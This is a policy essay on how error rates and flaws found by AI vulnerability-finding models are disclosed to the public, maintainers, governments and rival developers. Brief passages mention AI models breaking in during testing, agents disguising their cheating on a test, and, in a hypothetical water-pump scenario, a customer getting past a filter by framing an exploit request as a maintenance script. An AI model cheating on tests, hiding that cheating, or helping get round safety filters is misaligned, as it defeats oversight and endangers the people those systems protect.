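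*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, states that the bill spares smaller innovators by tying its requirements to large AI spending. But this also leaves out companies that sell vulnerability scanners built on other people's models, and a hospital needs error rates for those products too. The law could require every seller to publish simple counts from its logs, and require outside audits of only the largest. A small seller that hadn't measured recall could write "not measured".

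#### There aren't enough auditors

The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage of verifiers by delaying the six-monthly assessments until a year after a licensed verifier has room for clients, and by asking Congress's auditors to report on the market every year. It also protects verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. This should attract more firms but gives them less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their license has to be their main incentive for care.

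Measuring error rates takes fewer people than fully assessing catastrophic risk. If ten developers each released three models a year, 30 audits of 200 candidates each would take 48,000 hours, or a year's work for about 27 full-time reviewers. That number is manageable, given that the outside firms working for Anthropic reviewed 4,476 findings between May and November 2026, though not necessarily with two people on each. Enough qualified people exist, but many currently work for the companies they would have to audit.

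#### Foreign and open-weight developers escape

The FRONTIER Act applies to anyone who operates in American commerce, including foreign companies, but it would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in China that only posts a model online. No law can recall a model that people have already downloaded. H.R. 8094 exempts fully open-source models, and the White House framework appears to leave out open-weight models.

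The strongest objection to rules that block releases is that attackers can switch to a model that nobody blocked. This objection is weaker against disclosure rules. American companies would lose little business by publishing a precision figure, and a good figure might attract customers. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. A public laboratory could measure its recall, false-positive rate and success at building exploits, and publish the results beside the figures for closed models. The laboratory couldn't recover the developer's search logs, but these exist only if the developer searched for vulnerabilities.

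#### American law limits compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to silence companies and to make them speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the rule has a reasonable purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts are stricter about laws that require companies to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

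Error rates are probably among the easier things for the government to require, because a count such as "88 of 200 randomly chosen candidates were real" is close to a pure fact, while a company's statement that its model poses an acceptable risk is much closer to an opinion. A company could still argue that the word "vulnerability" is controversial, as curl's disputes over minor bugs suggest. Publishing the definition and the name of whoever judged the findings would weaken that argument, because the company would be reporting somebody's verdicts without having to endorse them.

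### Europe already requires error rates for content moderation

The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. These platforms use software to remove posts automatically. The software can miss a harmful post or remove a harmless one, the same two kinds of error that a vulnerability scanner makes.

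Each of these platforms must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its automated moderation twice a year, separately for each official EU language. It must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and the platform publishes the audit report and its own response to any recommendations. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide yearly turnover. Schneier and Lie asked for much the same combination for AI models.

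The breakdown by language is worth copying, for the same reason that a scanner's figures should be split by type of software. The Act is weaker on definitions and doesn't settle what a "rate of error" is. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. If only one in ten of the wronged users appeals successfully, the platform can report that it reversed 1% of removals, although the true error rate is 10%. A random sample of 400 removals would have estimated the true rate to within about 3 points. In November 2024 the Commission adopted standard reporting templates to make reports more comparable, and platforms began collecting data for them in July 2025, almost two years after the first of them came under the Act.

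Platforms also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analyzed the 353 million records that the eight largest social networks submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. VulnCheck made a similar comparison and found mismatches between Anthropic's ledger and its dashboard. Outsiders could make both checks because they had individual records as well as totals, so a law on AI error rates should require a ledger too.

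Enforcement has been slow. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, more than two years after the rules began to apply to X. An AI company would have replaced its model several times in that period. The Commission ordered X to pay €120 million for a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern error rates. An American law could avoid part of the delay by including the definitions from the start and by letting the auditor, not the company, draw the sample.

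## Sharing findings with maintainers, researchers, governments and rivals

Disclosure laws mostly determine what the public learns a few times a year. A volunteer maintainer whose code has a flaw that lets attackers into a hospital needs to know about it within days, including details that nobody should publish yet. Researchers, government agencies and rival AI companies need other parts of the same information at other times.

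### Maintainers and the 90-day deadline

Maintainers need a description of the flaw, steps that reproduce it and ideally a patch. They need these as soon as somebody has confirmed the flaw, through a private address that attackers can't read. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then stays silent for the usual 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. (Anthropic's promise in April to release its withheld documents within 135 days is 90 plus 45.)

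Without a deadline, a software company could leave a reported flaw unfixed for years while its customers stayed exposed. A deadline pressures maintainers who are stalling, but it doesn't help those with too many reports to read. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. At four hours each, these would take 280 hours a month instead of 36, or almost two full-time jobs, though some are only enquiries. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

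Even well-funded companies can struggle to keep up with the bugs that AI models find. A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt describes Microsoft engineers in "a mad dash" to keep up with Mythos Preview, which had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April alone.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, but slower reporting also carries a risk. Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and receives 45 at once. After 90 days it has fixed 30, and the finder publishes the other 15 without a patch. If the finder sends ten a month instead, the project fixes each flaw within a month of hearing about it. But the finder holds the last five for four months with no deadline running, and somebody else may find them in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's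 ledger that already had patches before Anthropic reported them, though Anthropic couldn't have counted on that.

The pace will matter more from January 2027, when Anthropic's deadlines fall to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. At 30 days, the project in the example would have fixed only ten of its 45 flaws before publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* therefore promises to try to agree on a pace before sending a project a large batch. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target drops to seven days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator.

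Anthropic will also generally accept the maintainer's severity rating. Maintainers often rate flaws lower than Claude does, so many flaws will probably move from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one.

Other maintainers want reports sooner, even unchecked ones. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request, and the model rated only 175 of them, about 15%, high or critical. Among reports that had gone through outside review, the share was about three quarters. Maintainers who ask for unchecked reports get mostly minor findings, along with false alarms that a reviewer would have removed. This can still be worthwhile for maintainers who know the code well enough to dismiss a bad report in minutes, but they can't judge that without knowing what share of the unchecked reports describe real flaws.

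### How much secrecy still protects

Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bargain behind coordinated disclosure no longer holds. Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, taught new members that they owed reporters a prompt answer and public credit. In return, reporters gave them rare insight and kept quiet until a fix was ready. Now anyone, including attackers, can run a model that finds the same flaws, so the insight and the silence are worth little, and the scarce skill is working out which findings are real.

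The duplicates on the Linux list support this. But the argument is weaker for flaws that only restricted models can find, and for software whose code isn't public. Valsorda adds that attackers probably also have trouble sorting real flaws from false ones. They have less trouble, though, because they need only one candidate that works.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw, including an open-source project's own patch, into a working exploit. Keeping quiet for weeks after a patch therefore protects users less than it used to. This is a good reason for projects to shorten the time between writing a fix and releasing it, but not to publish flaws that have no fix.

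Secrecy is hardest to keep when many products share a flaw. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Software makers secretly prepared patches and released them on the same day, but the details leaked about two weeks later. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, sees the same conditions in a set of flaws disclosed in October, and expects many more such cases because AI-assisted researchers are all searching the same foundational code.

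OpenAI has published a five-stage plan for fixing flaws found by AI, drawn from the PHP case. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the maintainers decide who learns first. They usually know best who depends on their code, but two volunteers may not know which manufacturers have copied it. A shared team could help, such as Akrites, which about 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched in June to give critical open-source projects a common response team and a single disclosure process (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). If the companies send their findings to the same team, it can also merge duplicates before a maintainer has to read them.

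Contracts can also restrict sharing. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing originally had to keep their findings inside the program, partly because they feared that publicity would make them targets. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed the rule in May, under pressure from lawmakers and others who thought it put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Partners may now share findings with outsiders, including maintainers, under responsible-disclosure standards.

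### Specialists and the software that models know least

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie argue that models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Models probably do worst on factory controllers, the built-in software of medical devices, and regional banks' systems. Even there, a model can help an attacker who supplies the knowledge it lacks, such as how heart monitors work. Schneier and Lie want specialists on the defending side to be able to combine their knowledge with the models too, through funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

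Their premise is still a conjecture, because nobody has published error rates for specialist software. But there is some evidence that expertise helps a model. For example, Li and colleagues' agent missed fewer memory flaws once they gave it a list of each project's memory functions. An engineer who knows which commands must never reach a running pump might well help at least as much.

A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether anyone needs Mythos to break software of this kind, given how insecure it typically is. If not, specialists could do a lot with public models, which weakens the case for giving them the most dangerous one. Attackers can use public models too, so there is more reason to pay the specialists.

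Another reader of the blog gave the standard reply to Schneier and Lie, that more users means more misuse and more leaks. That risk is real, but it also exists at the companies that already have access. Suppose each user has an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of misusing or leaking a model. With 1,000 users at large companies, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 63%. Adding 500 academics raises it to 78%.

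Access terms can lower these odds. If researchers use the model on the developer's servers, they can lose a password but not the model itself. The developer can also log their requests and limit each account to one type of device. But it should let researchers write their own prompts, which customers of Anthropic's ready-made scan can't do, because specialists apply their knowledge through the prompt.

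Most of the existing programs serve defenders:

- Anthropic has its Cyber Verification Program, and a separate External Researcher Access Program that supports work on benchmarks.
- OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).
- OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers training and technical support, as well as subsidized access, to people who protect essential services.
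- Its American branch covers water systems, electricity providers, regional banks and local governments, and includes a pilot to train state and local staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These programs reach much of the specialist software that worried Schneier and Lie. But a water company with access will look for flaws in its own pumps, while an independent researcher could test the model on 20 makes of pump and publish how often it was wrong. That would help every water company decide whether to trust the model. Researchers who depend on a developer's free credits may hesitate to publish a bad result, so a public fund should pay for at least part of their work.

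### Governments test, defend and attack

A government testing institute needs access to the model before release, a version without safeguards, and the developer's test results to compare with its own. It doesn't need a list of unpatched flaws in other people's software. Companies already share some of what it needs voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it gave British and American testers early versions of its filters.

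A cybersecurity agency needs to hear about such flaws, at least when they threaten a power grid or when attackers have started using them. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It is supposed to bring together the country's cybersecurity agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies to receive and patch flaws at unprecedented speed. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called these promises overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That seems right, because a clearinghouse can rank flaws and merge duplicates, but somebody who knows the code still has to fix them. It would also be overwhelmed if companies sent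 it their unreviewed candidates, of which Anthropic alone has more than 30,000.

Other officials get information by asking for it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, on what Mythos had found in financial infrastructure. The governor of the Bank of England had requested the briefing. A regulator like this usually needs only totals by type of system.

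Governments also break into computers, so an agency that hears about a flaw may prefer to keep it open. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep for offensive operations, and *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that this process must change because AI will find so many more flaws. Keeping flaws open is dangerous because exploits can leak. In 2017 criminals used one leaked from the National Security Agency in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. A company can reduce the risk by telling the maintainer no later than it tells the agency. The disclosure deadline then applies from the start, so the agency can't keep the flaw to itself for long.

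OpenAI set out what it wants from governments in a blueprint of October 21, 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. Several of its proposals concern the exchange of information:

- Harmonized rules should govern what frontier developers disclose and how they answer for it.
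- Public institutions should test models before release and support independent assessments.
- Developers and governments should use the lessons of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to improve monitoring and incident response.
- Developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users should all have a duty to secure the systems they control.

The blueprint also describes underfunded maintenance as an old problem that AI makes more urgent, and OpenSSL's maintainers would probably agree. Its aims are broad enough that "support independent assessments" could mean paying for an audit of false-alarm rates or merely welcoming one. It is reasonable to give hosts and users some of the duties, since a badly secured hospital is at risk whoever built the model, but the incident that OpenAI draws on began in OpenAI's own test environment.

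An earlier OpenAI proposal, from June, would have made CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology observed in a critique that the proposal's obligations have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. The October aims could have the same problem, because a testing institute can't examine every new model until it has enough staff and computing power, even if companies are willing to share.

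### What rivals can usefully tell each other

An AI company needs to know which prompts get past a rival's filter, because they might get past its own. It also needs reports of accidents during testing and warnings about customers banned for attacks, who can open an account with another company the same day. It has little use for a competitor's list of flaws in OpenBSD. Warnings about an active attacker are useful for hours or days, while a good test method stays useful for months.

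Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and their remedies, much as security researchers tell software makers about flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. OpenAI expects that people could misuse any company's frontier model for attacks, so it works through the Forum on shared threat models, which describe who might misuse a model and how. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* has more than 100 signatories, including its rivals Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to sharing a particular record, so the Forum's agreement is probably more useful.

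Anthropic discovered its own models' earlier break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which shows the value of sharing incident reports. A private warning from OpenAI could have prompted Anthropic to look sooner. But companies have a reason to delay such warnings, since a rival could use the news to win customers.

Test methods already circulate fairly freely. Anthropic, for example, supported the development of ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack. But the published paper about the test prompted OpenAI's agents to disguise their cheating. Companies could publish how a test works and what counts as success, and share the details of the scoring software only with other testers.

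### The standards-body talks and antitrust law

Companies could do more if a common body set the definitions and collected the results. In a July essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modeled on FINRA, a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them under government supervision. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have held talks about creating such a body, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the talks began before Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

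Such a body could agree fairly quickly on what "true positive rate" means. It would be less suited to deciding how many false alarms are too many, because its members would be setting the standard for their own products. FINRA answers to a government regulator that must approve most of its rules, and an AI version would need similar oversight. Large members might also write rules that only they could afford to follow.

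Competitors who set rules together can break antitrust law, which forbids agreements between them to limit what they sell. For example, agreeing to withhold every model whose exploit success rate exceeds 50% would restrict supply, even if the motive were good. A shared method for calculating precision is unlikely to hurt customers. Exchanging warnings about attacks is also much safer than restricting supply, and the US antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns.

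The fear of lawsuits has some basis. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

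Altman is probably right about attack warnings, incident reports and shared definitions, since the lawsuit is about a slowdown. Amodei's request makes more sense for agreements that would delay a release, such as a promise to wait for an audit. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which exchanges are safe without protecting an agreement that turned out to be about prices. In the meantime, companies can keep release dates and prices out of their safety talks and let a neutral organization collect sensitive figures.

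### One flaw, followed to all four recipients

Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in an open-source library that decodes commands for water pumps. Anyone on a water company's network could use the flaw to switch the pumps off. Two volunteers maintain the library, and three manufacturers build it into their controllers.

A reviewer reproduces the flaw a day later, and the developer sends the volunteers a report with a suggested patch. The flaw is critical, so under Anthropic's 2027 timetable the deadline is day 31. The volunteers tell the three manufacturers. Neither volunteer has worked with a pump, so on day 3 they also consult a university pump engineer. The engineer finds that the suggested patch would make the controllers ignore the emergency stop, so the volunteers start on another patch.

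On day 5 the developer searches its logs for the library's name and finds that a customer had the model write an exploit for the same flaw. The customer got past the developer's filter by presenting the attack as a maintenance script. The developer suspends the account and warns its rivals, since the customer may move to another model. On day 6 the pumps at a water company stop. The deadline shrinks to seven days, and the developer alerts the national cybersecurity agency. The manufacturers sell in Europe, where the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours. The volunteers release a working patch on day 11.

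| Recipient | What they receive | When | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | The flaw, steps to reproduce it and a suggested patch | Day 1 | The project's private security address |
| University engineer | The flaw and the suggested patch, in confidence | Day 3 | The maintainers |
| Rival companies | The wording that beat the filter and traces of the account, but not the flaw | Day 5 | An agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's |
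| Cybersecurity agency | The affected controllers, signs of an attack and a way to block it | Day 6 | A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle |
| Other researchers | Full technical details | Day 41, 30 days after the patch | A public advisory |

The developer told the agency a day too late. By day 5 it knew that a customer had a working exploit, and a warning that day might have let the water company block the attack. The developer may have waited because it feared the agency would keep the flaw for its own use. But the volunteers had been working on a patch since day 1, so the agency could not have kept the flaw open for long.
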